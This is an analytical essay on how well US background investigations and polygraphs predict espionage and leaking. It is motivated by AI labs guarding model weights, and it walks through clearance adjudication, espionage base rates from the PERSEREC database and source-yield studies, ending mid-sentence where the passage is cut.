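# How well background investigations and polygraphs predict insider risk, and how far AI labs should rely on them

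## What personnel vetting consists of and what it would mean for it to work

Personnel vetting is the set of checks an organisation makes on people before and during their time in a position of trust. It is meant to reduce insider risk, the chance that someone with authorised access will harm the organisation by spying, leaking, theft or sabotage. Its best-known product is the security clearance, an official finding that a person may receive classified information up to a certain level. About 4.2 million people held an American clearance in October 2019, according to the latest public count in the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023).

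Governments built their vetting procedures to protect state secrets. The companies that train the most capable AI models now have a similar problem, because an employee who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, has the model itself. How much vetting would protect these companies depends on what the checks consist of and what it means for them to work.

### One Top Secret case

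Suppose an American intelligence agency wants to hire a software engineer for a job that involves Top Secret information, the level at which disclosure could do "exceptionally grave damage" to national security. She cannot apply for a clearance herself, so the agency makes her a conditional offer and sponsors her. It bases the depth of its checks on how much harm someone in the job could do. Her job requires a Tier 5 investigation under the five-tier scheme that the government is phasing out. The same job falls in the High tier of the three-tier scheme replacing it, according to the government fact sheet *Personnel Vetting Basics*.

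Her first task is a long questionnaire. She lists where she has lived and worked, her foreign travel and her close associates, and she must report matters such as arrests and illegal drug use. The form for national security jobs has long been Standard Form 86 (SF-86). Its successor, the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire, merges the SF-86 with the forms for less sensitive jobs. The White House budget office approved it in November 2023, according to Federal News Network's *Goodbye SF-86?* (2024). The changeover has barely started. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, reports that just over 300 of the new forms were collected between April and June 2026, during a trial with people updating their details. A new applicant in 2026 would almost certainly still fill in the SF-86.

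The agency then runs quick checks of her credit, identity, citizenship and criminal record. Based on these, it may let her start work with an interim clearance before anyone has finished, or perhaps begun, the full investigation, according to *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, published by the research institute RAND.

The background investigation comes next. For most agencies, the investigator works for or under the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of what is now the Department of War. According to its *Personnel Vetting* page, DCSA handles 95% of all federal background investigations. The Central Intelligence Agency investigates its own people. The investigator interviews the engineer about her answers, looking for gaps and contradictions. The interview has no pass mark, and the investigator does not make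 the decision.

According to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for people with clearances, record checks cover an applicant's jobs, schooling and addresses, police and court files, and credit reports. The investigator also searches the files of federal agencies such as the FBI and talks to people who know her. The University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Frequently Asked Questions* for its cleared staff lists these people as co-workers, employers, friends, educators and neighbours. All of this goes into a report, and the facts that bear on whether the government can trust her, such as a debt or a close relative abroad, are known in the field as issue information.

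A different official, the adjudicator, reads the report and decides. Adjudicators across the government work from the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017); the Security Executive Agent is the Director of National Intelligence, acting as the head of clearance policy. There are thirteen guidelines:

| Guideline | What can count against a person |
|---|---|
| A. Allegiance to the United States | Support for espionage, sabotage, terrorism or violent overthrow of the government |
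| B. Foreign influence | Relatives, contacts or property abroad that someone could use as a lever |
| C. Foreign preference | Acts that put another country's interests first |
| D. Sexual behaviour | Criminal or compulsive conduct, or conduct that invites blackmail |
| E. Personal conduct | Dishonesty and rule-breaking, including lies during vetting |
| F. Financial considerations | Unpaid debts or unexplained wealth |
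| G. Alcohol consumption | Drinking that impairs judgement |
| H. Drug involvement and substance misuse | Illegal drugs or misuse of legal ones |
| I. Psychological conditions | Conditions that impair judgement, stability or reliability |
| J. Criminal conduct | Crimes, including some that never led to a conviction |
| K. Handling protected information | Earlier carelessness or violations with sensitive material |
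| L. Outside activities | Outside work that conflicts with security duties |
| M. Use of information technology | Misuse of computer systems |

Few facts settle a case by themselves. Under what the guidelines call the whole-person concept, the adjudicator weighs how serious, recent and frequent the conduct was, how old the person was, why she did it, whether she has changed, and whether someone could use it to pressure her. An old credit-card debt that the engineer has paid down will probably not disqualify her, but hiding it might. *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026) warns that concealing drug use can raise a more serious concern than the use itself.

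The applicant bears the burden of proof. The adjudicator may approve her only if approval is clearly consistent with national security, and must resolve any doubt against her. Guideline A acknowledges that "there is no positive test for allegiance, but there are negative indicators." An adjudicator can look for reasons to distrust the applicant and, finding none, infers trust.

Most agencies stop there, but some intelligence and law enforcement agencies also give a polygraph test. An instrument records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions, then the examiner infers from the charts whether the person is lying. The engineer may face one of two versions. The counterintelligence-scope test covers espionage, sabotage, terrorism, unauthorised disclosure, hidden foreign contacts and misuse of government computers, according to a summary of the policy by ClearanceJobs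 (2015). The expanded-scope test, once known as "full scope", adds crime, drugs and lies on security forms, under a separate directive of the Security Executive Agent.

It is unclear what a bad polygraph result means for an applicant. The adjudicative guidelines forbid agencies to act against someone based on the examiner's reading of the charts unless they also have other significant information. Yet Walsh and colleagues write that some agencies require applicants to pass, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the FBI lets applicants appeal certain polygraph results, which suggests that an agency can reject someone because of the result alone.

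If the decision is favourable, she becomes eligible for access, but she sees a particular secret only if her work requires it. She also enters continuous vetting, a system of automated record checks covering terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime, credit, public records and information specific to her agency. She must report certain changes in her own life and worrying behaviour in others. She also updates her questionnaire every five years, a rule that DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026) applies to contractors at every clearance level.

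Until recently an investigator would also have reinvestigated her about every five years. DCSA ended these reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026. An investigator now returns mainly in response to an alert or a report, so after the first investigation the government depends much more on what databases record and what people choose to report. Walsh and colleagues describe all federal employees, contractors and service members as enrolled, but the Performance Accountability Council put the figure at 78% for the quarter to June 2026. The Council expects it to rise as it adds people in public-trust and low-risk jobs, who do not need access to classified information.

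### What vetting might predict

Whether vetting works depends on which outcome it is meant to predict, and there are at least five. Espionage is secretly passing information to a foreign state, whose intelligence service sometimes coaches the spy. A leaker gives material to a journalist or posts it online, perhaps out of conscience, vanity or a grudge, and may have no foreign contact and earn nothing from it. An employee who takes files to a competitor or a start-up may look like anyone else changing jobs. A saboteur wants to damage the work rather than take it. The fifth outcome is ordinary misconduct, such as expense fraud, drunkenness on duty, false statements and petty theft.

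Vetting can predict misconduct better than it predicts espionage. An applicant whom two employers dismissed for dishonesty has already done what a third employer fears, and the dismissals are on file. An unpaid debt or past drug use is much less direct evidence that someone will spy. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review that is still a standard reference on polygraph evidence, posed as an open question whether an applicant's past drug use, or lying about it, predicts future spying.

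The American system partly reflects this difference. Officials decide whether a person is suitable for a government job by looking at things like workplace misconduct, crime, dishonesty and heavy drinking, while a clearance decision is about whether to trust the person with secrets. But the two decisions draw on many of the same investigative steps, and most of the thirteen guidelines for clearances deal with everyday failings, for which records exist.

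Research leans the same way. The *Background Evaluation/Investigation* page from OPM, the government's personnel office, recommends background checks for positions of trust and lists three research works, on job applicants, employee suitability, and alcohol misuse by airline pilots. Going by their titles, none is about betrayal. So when someone reports that background checks "predict" bad behaviour, it matters which behaviour they counted, because an AI lab worried about a foreign state stealing its weights learns little from a finding about absenteeism.

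### The arithmetic of a rare condition

Predictive validity is how well a vetting result predicts what the person later does. The most direct way to measure it would be to vet a large group, hire everyone regardless of the result, wait ten years, and compare how often people with good and bad results betrayed their employer. No agency would do this with real secrets. Agencies reject the people they distrust, so nobody finds out what those people would have done, and they count undiscovered spies as loyal employees. Most evidence on vetting is therefore indirect.

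The other terms are easiest to explain with a medical example. A clinic tests the blood of 1,000 people for a disease that 10 of them have. The base rate, the share of the group that has the disease, is 1%.

| | Has the disease | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| Negative test | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The test catches 8 of the 10 sick people, so its sensitivity is 80%. It also flags 99 healthy people, a tenth of all the healthy, and these are false positives. The positive predictive value is the chance that a person who tests positive is sick, which here is 8 out of 107, or about 7.5%. The test flags about twelve healthy people for every sick person it catches, a ratio that polygraph researchers call the false positive index.

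Suppose 10 of 1,000 people have a disease, and a test catches 80% of the sick and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy. It will flag about 8 sick people and 99 healthy ones. This surprises most people because the test sounds decent, but healthy people outnumber sick ones 99 to 1, so even a 10% error rate among them produces more positives than the sick do. If 100 of the 1,000 had the disease, the same test would flag 80 sick people and 90 healthy ones, and someone who tested positive would have a nearly even chance of being sick.

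Overall accuracy makes this problem hard to see. The test gives the right answer for 899 of the 1,000 people, but a doctor who declared everyone healthy without testing them would be right for 990.

Negative results need the same care in interpretation. Of the 893 people who tested negative, 2 are ill, or about 0.2%, compared with 1% of everyone tested. The test does help, but people who test negative are likely to be healthy mostly because the disease is rare. Similarly, an agency with very few known spies among its cleared staff has not shown that vetting kept spies out. It would need to know how many there would have been without vetting.

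The clinic could also lower its threshold and catch the last two patients, but it would get many more false alarms. The rule that adjudicators resolve doubt against the applicant sets a similarly low threshold in advance, so some trustworthy people will be rejected. A loose first test can work in medicine when a better second test, such as a biopsy or a scan, soon clears the healthy. The National Research Council found no such follow-up test for the polygraph, which leaves only further investigation, and that is slow and may never prove a person innocent.

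### Detection, deterrence and admission

Vetting might do some good even if it is bad at detection, meaning telling dangerous people from harmless ones. It may deter people with something to hide from applying, or from stealing because they know a test is coming. It may also lead people to confess, on the form, in the interview or in the polygraph room, to something that no record would have revealed. An admission gives the adjudicator a fact to weigh, whatever the polygraph charts show.

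The National Research Council's committee thought that polygraph screening probably has some value both for deterring people and for drawing out confessions. It based this view on field reports and indirect scientific evidence. That support is thin, but stronger evidence of deterrence would be hard to get because people who stay away can't be counted. The committee also pointed out that the value depends on people believing the test works, not on whether it does. A useless machine could therefore deter applicants and draw out confessions for years if people believed in it.

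The polygraph's deterrent effect is fragile because it depends on people believing the test works, and a foreign service that knows the machine's limits can tell its agents. The committee warned that overconfidence in the polygraph could lead agencies to relax other precautions. A test that deters a few amateurs might then leave the organisation more exposed to a professional.

Agencies can count admissions, unlike deterred applicants, and have an obvious interest in doing so. But the committee found no clear and stable agreement on how to judge the answers in any agency that screens by polygraph. If an applicant is asked about passing secrets and admits to having once taken a document home by mistake, that might be counted as a success for the test or as a failure. A long list of confessions to drug use and padded expenses would show that polygraph sessions get people to admit things, but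 it would be very weak evidence that they get admissions from spies, who have the most reason to keep quiet.

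## How often cleared people spy or leak, and when they turn

Unlike the clinic in the medical example, which knew that 1% of its patients were ill, agencies that vet people don't know the rate of betrayal among them. The public record of American spies allows a rough estimate, and it gives some idea of whether these people were already spying, or in some kind of trouble, when the government vetted them.

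Most of that record comes from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC). The Pentagon set it up in 1986, after investigators caught John Walker, a Navy radioman who had spied for the Soviet Union for about 20 years. The centre keeps a database of Americans who committed espionage and related offences. Its fourth public study, Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), covers 209 people.

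### Who is in the database

PERSEREC's researchers built the database from newspapers, biographies and collections of case histories, and filled gaps from classified files. Courts convicted most of the 209. The others defected, killed themselves, received immunity or pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, and the researchers included them where there was clear evidence that they had spied or tried to. In 186 cases the offence was traditional espionage, meaning passing defence secrets, usually to a foreign government. Most of the remaining 23 acted as unregistered agents of a foreign state or broke export controls, sometimes without handling anything classified.

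The database leaves out anyone who hasn't been caught, and cases can take decades to become public. *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (Wood and Wiskoff, 1992), the first study in the series, covered 117 people. The total rose to 150 in 2002, 173 in 2008 and 209 in Herbig's study, partly because old cases came to light. Cuba recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983, for example, but the public didn't learn of it until 2013. The figures for recent years are therefore probably too low.

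### Most had already passed a check

Two-thirds of the 209 held a security clearance when they began.

| Clearance when the offending began | 1947–79 | 1980–89 | 1990–2015 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | 38 | 31 | 26 | 95 |
| Secret or Confidential | 13 | 19 | 11 | 43 |
| None | 12 | 21 | 29 | 62 |
| Unknown | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 68 | 74 | 67 | 209 |

Of the 62 people without a clearance, 21 relied on an accomplice who had access, 16 passed only unclassified information and five stole classified material. One of those five was a messenger at a transcription company who took home secret testimony he was supposed to tear up. Another twelve had once had access and passed on, or tried to pass on, what they remembered or had kept. Those twelve and the 138 who held a clearance make 150 people, or 72% of all the offenders, whom the government had at some point judged trustworthy.

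Of the 150, 147 (98%) seem to have turned after the government cleared them. The exceptions in Herbig's case histories are Velazquez, Ana Montes and Kendall Myers, who all agreed to work for Cuba before starting the government careers in which they spied.

The true share is probably lower. Herbig describes only some of the spies' lives in detail, and a spy who was already an agent when hired has good reason to deny it. Vetting, or the fear of it, may also keep out some planted agents, and a list of known spies will include few of those. The list does include Glenn Shriver, whom Chinese intelligence officers paid $70,000 to apply to the State Department and the CIA. He failed the State Department's exam twice and was arrested in 2010 before he had seen any secrets.

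Age and military rank give a rough idea of how long people had been working before they turned. In the 1980s more than half of new offenders were under 30, many of them junior servicemen who hoped to make money and usually failed. Among those who began after 1990, 16% were under 30 and 51% were 40 or older. Of the 80 servicemen whose rank Herbig gives, 64 had risen above the three lowest enlisted grades, which usually takes a couple of years.

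If someone gets a clearance at 25 and starts spying or leaking at 45, no check at 25 could have found a failed marriage, debt or missed promotion from the years in between.

### Why they did it

Herbig's coders gave each person one main motive.

| Main motive | 1947–79 | 1980–89 | 1990–2015 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 | 102 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 | 52 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 | 27 |
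| Pleasing or helping someone | 5 | 7 | 7 | 19 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

These judgements about motive come from written sources, and caught spies tend to describe their own motives favourably. The broad pattern is still informative. Money was the main motive for about half of the spies, but since 1990 divided loyalties, meaning a commitment to another country or cause, have become almost as common.

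The adjudicative guidelines give considerable weight to blackmail, yet coercion was the main motive for only five people in the database, all of whom began before 1980. Blackmail may be a minor threat, or vetting may work here because adjudicators turn away the people whom a foreign service could most easily pressure. The database can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

Disgruntlement seems to differ from the other motives because it usually begins at work. Herbig defines it as resentment or disappointment over treatment, typically in a job. It was a primary or secondary motive for 59 of the 209, or 28%. A check before hiring can't detect resentment that the employer later causes.

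Most offenders, 120 of the 207 for whom there is information, also approached the other side themselves. Foreign intelligence services recruited 57, and friends or relatives recruited the other 30. In many of these cases, a search for suspicious foreign contacts would therefore have found nothing until the person called or walked into an embassy.

### Warning signs, and what is missing from them

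Herbig also counted troubles in the offenders' lives. Most of the troubles came in the six months before the person began offending. One person can appear in several rows.

| Reported sign | People | Share of 209 |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble with debt | 68 | 33% |
| Greed, or wanting money | 36 | 17% |
| Financial irresponsibility | 22 | 11% |
| Marital problems | 20 | 10% |
| Began an extramarital affair | 20 | 10% |
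| Separation or divorce | 19 | 9% |
| Conflict, personal or at work, that set off the offence | 16 | 8% |
| Unexplained wealth while spying | 44 | 21% |

The table does not cover alcohol. Foreign ties are hard to judge from the published figures, but Secrecy News, summarising Herbig's 2008 study, reported that 65% of American spies were native born.

Herbig also cites a 2006 Carnegie Mellon University study that compared spies with people who had sabotaged their employers' computer systems. It found that stressful events, including punishment at work, often came before the offence, that worrying behaviour was often visible beforehand, and that employers often missed or ignored broken rules. Other research Herbig cites describes a "critical pathway" on which personal and professional stress pushes a vulnerable person towards an offence. These stresses include marriage, births, promotion and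 moving house.

Almost everyone with a job goes through some of those. Showing that a sign predicts spying also requires counting how often it occurs among cleared people who never spied. Herbig gives a rough comparison of this kind for sex. Men make up 91% of the 209, but about 80% of the people with the opportunity were also men, because four times as many men as women hold the government and military jobs that give access to defence secrets. Knowing that someone is a man therefore barely changes the odds. Divorce may be similar, since Herbig thinks its rise among spies reflects its rise in American society.

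There is no such comparison for debt. Debt would be useless as a sign if a third of loyal cleared staff had also had trouble with it at some point, but somewhat useful if only a tenth had. The 33% could also be too high or too low. Reporters look for money troubles in spies' lives but don't write about the finances of loyal staff, which inflates the figure relative to any ordinary record. But for many of the 209, the sources don't mention debt, and some of those people must have had it.

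The list also includes only spies who were caught. Volunteers most often started by contacting a foreign embassy, even though the press has widely reported that the FBI watches the embassies spies are likely to approach. Careful spies are probably under-represented, and they may have fewer financial problems.

### A rough base rate for espionage

The calculation takes four steps, using the most recent group because the threat and the rules have changed least since then.

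1. Herbig's database has 37 people who began between 1990 and 2015 and held a clearance at the time. Over 26 years that is about 1.4 a year.
2. About 4.24 million people were eligible for classified information in October 2019, according to ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), from the office of the Director of National Intelligence. The figure for 2015 was almost the same. Dividing one by the other gives one known offender a year for every 3 million cleared people.
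3. If agencies have caught only one offender in ten, the real rate is one a year for every 300,000, or about 14 new offenders a year across the government.
4. If a typical person stays cleared for ten years, roughly 1 in 30,000 will offend in that time.

Using a different count of cleared people would change the rate only moderately. The 2013 peak of 5.1 million, reported in the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink*, would lower it by about a sixth. Including only the 2.95 million people in the 2019 count who had access at the time would raise it by a little under half. ClearanceJobs puts the number at roughly 5.5 million in early fiscal 2026, but that count is not directly comparable because it comes from a series that the Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY25-Q4 & FY26-Q1)* describes as covering the Defense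 Department.

Adding the six people in the recent group who spied, or tried to, after losing their access would raise the rate by about a sixth. The tenfold allowance for undetected cases is a guess and a much bigger source of error. Nobody has measured the real number. Herbig says there are undoubtedly more cases, some secret and others undiscovered, but gives no estimate. The ten-year rate is about 1 in 100,000 if agencies catch one case in three, and about 1 in 10,000 if they catch one in thirty.

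The rate also differs greatly by clearance level. Of the 37 recent offenders, 26 held Top Secret clearances, although only about 1.4 million of the 4.24 million cleared people did. Each year there was one known offender for every 1.4 million people with Top Secret clearance, compared with one for every 6.8 million at lower levels. The fivefold gap probably arises because people with Top Secret access have more to sell and attract more attention from foreign services. With the tenfold allowance, about 1 in 14,000 people with Top Secret clearance would offend over ten years.

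This rate is the better guide for an employer whose staff all handle something a foreign state badly wants. It implies about one spy every 28 years in an organisation of 5,000 people. A small organisation with unusually valuable secrets could face a much higher rate, which the government-wide average would not show.

The Cato Institute (2021), a libertarian think tank, estimated that about 1 in 2.2 million foreign-born people in the United States committed an espionage-related crime each year and was found out. This estimate is a loose check on the order of magnitude of the rate for vetted Americans. The two rates are surprisingly similar, since most foreign-born residents have no access to secrets. Vetting might explain some of that, but the two counts also define the offence differently, and the Cato figure includes theft from companies.

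Suppose 33% of spies and 10% of loyal staff have trouble with debt. Someone in debt is then about three times as likely to spy as the average cleared person, with a ten-year risk of about 1 in 9,000 instead of 1 in 30,000. An agency that dismissed everyone in debt would lose about 9,000 loyal people for each spy it removed, and more if debt were less strongly linked to spying.

### Leaking is harder to count

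Herbig classes seven of the 209 as leakers and discusses Edward Snowden as an eighth. All eight began after 1990, or about one every three years. But she also reports at least a dozen leak prosecutions under President Obama's attorney general, after only a few in the decades before. A dozen prosecutions over the seven years from 2009 to 2015 is about 1.7 a year, more than five times the rate for those eight.

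The jump followed a change in which cases prosecutors chose to pursue, so neither number is a good measure of how often people leak. If all the defendants held clearances, the higher number works out to about one prosecution a year for every 2.5 million cleared people. This is close to the rate for known espionage, but the allowance for undetected cases should probably be much larger. Someone who talks to a reporter once may leave no payments or secret meetings to trace, and the government may prefer not to confirm in court that a story was true.

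If one leaker in ten is prosecuted, about 1 in 25,000 cleared people would leak over ten years, rising to 1 in 2,500 if only one leaker in a hundred is prosecuted. The public record doesn't rule out either rate of prosecution. A looser definition of a leak, such as confirming a detail to a journalist, would raise both estimates.

### What a check at hiring could catch

A check at hiring can only find people who already intend to betray their employer, or who already show a sign that an adjudicator would act on. The public record suggests that the first group is small. It includes three of the 150 offenders who ever held a clearance (2%), or perhaps 5% after allowing for early recruitment that never became public.

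The second group is larger but harder to count. Of the 209 people, 68 had debt problems and 52 were motivated mainly by divided loyalties, so at most 120 people, or 57%, had either sign. That is a generous upper limit on what an investigator could have found, because it assumes that every debt and foreign attachment existed and was visible at hiring. Herbig's debt figures describe the months before the offence, which for many people was long after they were hired. If between a quarter and a half of these signs existed at hiring, a perfect investigator would have found something in 14% to 29% of cases.

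A reasonable working estimate is therefore that 5% to 30% of the people who later betrayed their employer would probably have looked unacceptable when they joined. The lower end is more realistic for an employer that acts only on clear evidence of intent. To reach the upper end, an employer would have to reject people for debts and foreign ties that many loyal applicants share. These percentages leave out anyone whom vetting turned away or deterred.

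There seems to be no official count of cleared people charged in 2025 and 2026, so any recent total is a minimum. Public cases from 2026 include an intelligence agency employee who pleaded guilty to attempted espionage and whom investigators described as disgruntled with the Trump administration (DiMolfetta 2026, *Intelligence agency employee pleads guilty to trying to share classified info*). They also include a contractor arrested for allegedly leaking national defense information (Justice Department 2026, *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information*).

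Foreign recruiters also have a reason to wait until vetting is over, since an applicant might never get the job, while someone with a clearance already has access to secrets. In June 2026 American prosecutors said that fake consulting companies had persuaded officials to sell sensitive government information (DiMolfetta 2026, *China used websites to target security-clearance holders, officials say*).

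## Which parts of a background investigation turn up disqualifying facts

The estimate that 5% to 30% of future offenders would have looked unacceptable when they joined assumes that investigators find everything. In practice, they depend on what applicants write down, what acquaintances will tell a stranger and what is on file. Most of the evidence on how useful these sources are comes from studies that the American government ran between 1979 and 2005, while it was deciding how long and thorough investigations had to be. The researchers counted how often each source produced an issue but did not track who later betrayed the government, so the studies don't show whether those issues predict betrayal.

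### The 1996 study

*SSBI Source Yield* (Carney, 1996) examined 1,028 Single Scope Background Investigations (SSBIs) of people who had not been investigated before. The SSBI was the forerunner of today's Tier 5 investigation, and officials wanted to know whether investigators could safely look back seven years instead of ten. Carney worked at PERSEREC, the Pentagon research centre behind the espionage database.

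Five experienced adjudicators read files from the CIA, the Defense Department, the government's personnel office and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites. They picked people aged 28 or over whose files contained at least one issue, and recorded each issue, its source and how many years back the investigator had to go to find it. The sampling method varied, from taking an agency's most recent cases to taking every case that qualified, so the percentages can't be given a margin of error.

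Money was the first issue listed in 28% of the 1,028 applicants' files, and foreign influence in 15%. Alcohol, drugs, mental health and personal conduct were each listed first in about 12%. Allegiance was listed first in only two files.

Applicants supplied most of this information themselves. In 60% of the files they had reported an issue on the questionnaire, and in another 21% they had left it off the form but disclosed it in the interview. In the other 19%, the information came from interviews with other people or from records.

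The 81% is a share of only the problems that came to light, so the sample leaves out any applicant who hid a debt that no bank, relative or employer revealed. Applicants also knew that an investigator would check their answers and that they could lose the job for lying. An employer that used only a questionnaire and an interview would probably get less candour, because its applicants would have less reason to expect to be caught.

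### What other people and records added

Carney's team also counted how often each source told investigators about an issue that the applicant had not disclosed.

| Source | Files in which investigators used it | Gave any information about an issue | Gave an issue the applicant had not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former spouses | 163 | 62% | 12.3% |
| Financial records | 987 | 29% | 7.2% |
| Employers and co-workers | 1,005 | 24% | 5.6% |
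| References the investigator found | 963 | 18% | 4.2% |
| Relatives | 204 | 53% | 3.9% |
| Employment records | 970 | 14% | 3.8% |
| Local police and courts | 1,001 | 30% | 3.3% |
| References the applicant named | 928 | 15% | 3.2% |
| Neighbours | 983 | 10% | 2.3% |
| FBI name check | 1,008 | 9% | 1.2% |
| Residence records | 556 | 4% | 0% |
| Education records | 666 | 1% | 0% |

Former spouses revealed new issues at the highest rate, but investigators interviewed them in only 163 cases, which produced 20 issues. Financial records produced 71, more than any other source. Relatives knew almost as much as former spouses but told investigators something new only a third as often, presumably because they wanted the applicant to get the job.

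Investigators questioned neighbours in 983 cases and learned of 23 undisclosed issues, or one for every 43 cases. Credit reports revealed something new three times as often and take far less time to obtain. School and residence records exposed no hidden issues, but they confirmed that applicants were who they claimed to be, which helps catch false identities.

Local police and courts had relevant information in 30% of cases, but applicants had usually admitted it already, perhaps because they knew that an arrest leaves a record. Checking these records may do more good by encouraging applicants to be honest on the form than by catching those who lie.

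### Whom the agencies turned away

The team then looked more closely at 187 files in which applicants had given no solid information about the first issue, either on the form or in the interview. It could locate 177 of them. Agencies had approved 108 of these people and denied 43, and two had resigned over security issues. Most of the rest were still waiting for a decision.

Of the 45 people who were denied or resigned, 17 had a financial issue, 14 a personal conduct issue and nine a drug issue, together 88.9% of the cases. Of the other five cases, three concerned crime, one mental health and one a security violation. None of the 45 cases concerned foreign influence, although it was one of the most common issues in the full sample.

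Carney also compared how serious the applicants had made their problems sound with how serious other sources made them sound. In 93.3% of the 45 cases, the applicant had understated the problem. But the team had chosen these files because the applicants had held something back, and nobody recorded how many of the more forthcoming applicants were refused or whether they understated their problems too. The figure shows that people who hide an issue rarely volunteer how bad it is, but it can't be used to estimate how much refused applicants in general understate their problems.

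In 46 of the 177 files, all from the CIA, the solid evidence came from a polygraph session. Carney classed these as disclosures by the applicants, who told the examiner what they had withheld on the form and in the interview. Of these 46 people, 20 (43%) were denied or resigned, compared with 25 (19%) of the other 131 people in the sample.

These admissions were also fairly accurate. Among the refused applicants, the seriousness of what they admitted in the polygraph session matched what other sources reported 88.2% of the time. Carney advised investigators to listen to the applicant and check with other sources, with or without a polygraph.

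The applicants may have opened up because they believed the polygraph worked, or because the examiner asked harder questions for longer. Carney had no comparison group of CIA applicants who went through an equally long and tough interview without a polygraph, so the study can't separate these explanations.

The results were mixed on the original question of whether investigations should look back seven years or ten. Seven years was enough for 97.6% of all the files but only 86.6% of those in which the applicant had not disclosed the issue. Six of the 45 denials and resignations depended on something eight to ten years old. Without the polygraph cases, one in 25 did. Carney left the choice to policymakers.

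### The 1979 survey

An older survey, the DCI Security Committee's *Personnel Security Survey* (1980), covered ordinary investigations as well as troubled ones. The committee consisted of security officials under the Director of Central Intelligence, who then headed the American intelligence agencies. The survey covered 5,204 investigations that ten agencies had decided between October 1978 and January 1979. Investigators had found adverse information in 1,261 of them (24%), and the agencies had refused a clearance or a job in 254 (5% of the total). The agencies therefore approved four out of five people with adverse information.

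All of Carney's files contained an issue, so the 24% helps estimate how his table would apply to investigations in general. If a quarter of investigations contain an issue, neighbours would tell investigators something new in only about 1 in 180 investigations. This figure is rough because the two studies were 17 years apart and defined an issue differently.

The committee ranked sources by how often each was the only one to supply a fact that counted towards a refusal, adjusting for how often investigators used it. The polygraph came first and the applicant interview second, followed by interviews with employers and co-workers, police checks and references the investigator had found. School records, neighbours and the applicant's own references ranked low. Most of this agrees with Carney's table, which makes the pattern more believable than either study would alone. The main exception is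 credit checks, which ranked only in the middle in 1979, possibly because credit files were less complete then.

The agencies differed greatly in how they used what they found. Some refused nobody in the sample, while the FBI, whose sample included only applicants for special agent, refused 38%. The committee couldn't fully explain the differences but suggested that some agencies had stricter standards and others attracted different applicants. The number of facts counted as disqualifying therefore depends heavily on the agency.

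In 59% of the cases with adverse information, applicants had admitted everything they were asked about. In 15% they had lied, and in 3% they had admitted part and lied about part. In the remaining 22% or so, nobody had asked them about it before or during the investigation. Investigators were especially likely not to ask about money, health and sexual conduct. The committee thought this happened too often, and it is easy to fix.

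By the time of Carney's study, an interview had become a standard part of the investigation, and the share of cases in which applicants disclosed the issue themselves had reached 81%. The questionnaire had changed much less. Carney's 60% is close to the 57% in a similar 1990 study, which the Director of Central Intelligence published in 1991. The interview probably explains much of the improvement since 1979, but the comparison is loose because Carney left out everyone under 28 and counted disclosures differently.

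The survey also gives rare evidence of what investigators missed. One agency had recently recorded drug experimentation in 46% of several thousand cases involving people fairly typical of the general population. In the survey, adjudicators cited drug experimentation in only 4% of investigations, and any drug issue in less than 7%. Two agencies with intensive interview programmes, one of which also used the polygraph, reported 14% and 18%. Some adjudicators may not have recorded a few marijuana cigarettes, but a gap this large suggests that most agencies failed to learn about most of their applicants' drug use, which was grounds for many refusals at the time.

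The polygraph results come entirely from the CIA. It turned down 21.4% of the 327 people it tested and 7.2% of the 180 it didn't. Examiners usually tested people after the investigation, so they could confront applicants with what investigators had learned. The survey doesn't explain why some people were tested and others weren't, and the way they were selected could account for part of the difference.

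The polygraph was the only source for 84 of the 409 facts that counted against refused applicants. Forty-seven of those 84 were about drugs or alcohol.

Bosshardt, DuBois and colleagues (1988), in *The Investigative Interview*, reviewed the research on questioning applicants directly, which by then was the main way of screening people for Top Secret clearances, and found only a few studies. In 1981 the Defense Investigative Service, which ran the Pentagon's investigations, found that interviews brought out damaging information that traditional investigations missed. A 1988 study by Jayne found that an interview produced as much damaging information as a polygraph. If Jayne was right, much of what the CIA learned in polygraph sessions came from the questioning, and an employer without polygraphs could get much of the benefit from skilled interviewers.

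Some of the 1979 refusals would be unlawful or pointless today. Twenty-three of the 409 facts concerned homosexual conduct, and agencies refused people in 77% of the cases where it came up. The current guidelines forbid adjudicators to hold sexual orientation alone against anyone. As with marijuana, whether agencies treat such a fact as disqualifying depends heavily on the attitudes of the time.

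### Dropping the weakest sources

If neighbours and references add so little, an agency could save money by questioning them only when something else looks wrong. PERSEREC tested this on the periodic reinvestigations of people with Top Secret clearances. *Implementation of a Two-Phase SSBI-PR at DSS* (Kramer, Crawford and Richmond, 2005) describes the test and the research that led to it.

In 2001 a team read 4,721 reinvestigation files from the four agencies Carney had used. Depending on the agency, the questionnaire, the interview and the credit report together identified 87% to 95% of the files with an issue, and 92% to 100% of the cases in which the agency took action against someone.

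PERSEREC then designed a reinvestigation in two phases. Investigators would start with sources such as the questionnaire, interview, credit report, police checks, employers and former spouses. They would go on to references, neighbours and residence records only if the first phase turned up an issue. The Defense Security Service (DSS), which had taken over the Pentagon's investigations, used this method for all 15,668 of its reinvestigations in the 2003 fiscal year and stopped after the first phase in 85% of them.

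To find out what it had missed, DSS took a random sample of 391 files that it had closed early, reopened them and carried out the second phase. In 387 of them the extra work produced nothing relevant. The other four contained the following:

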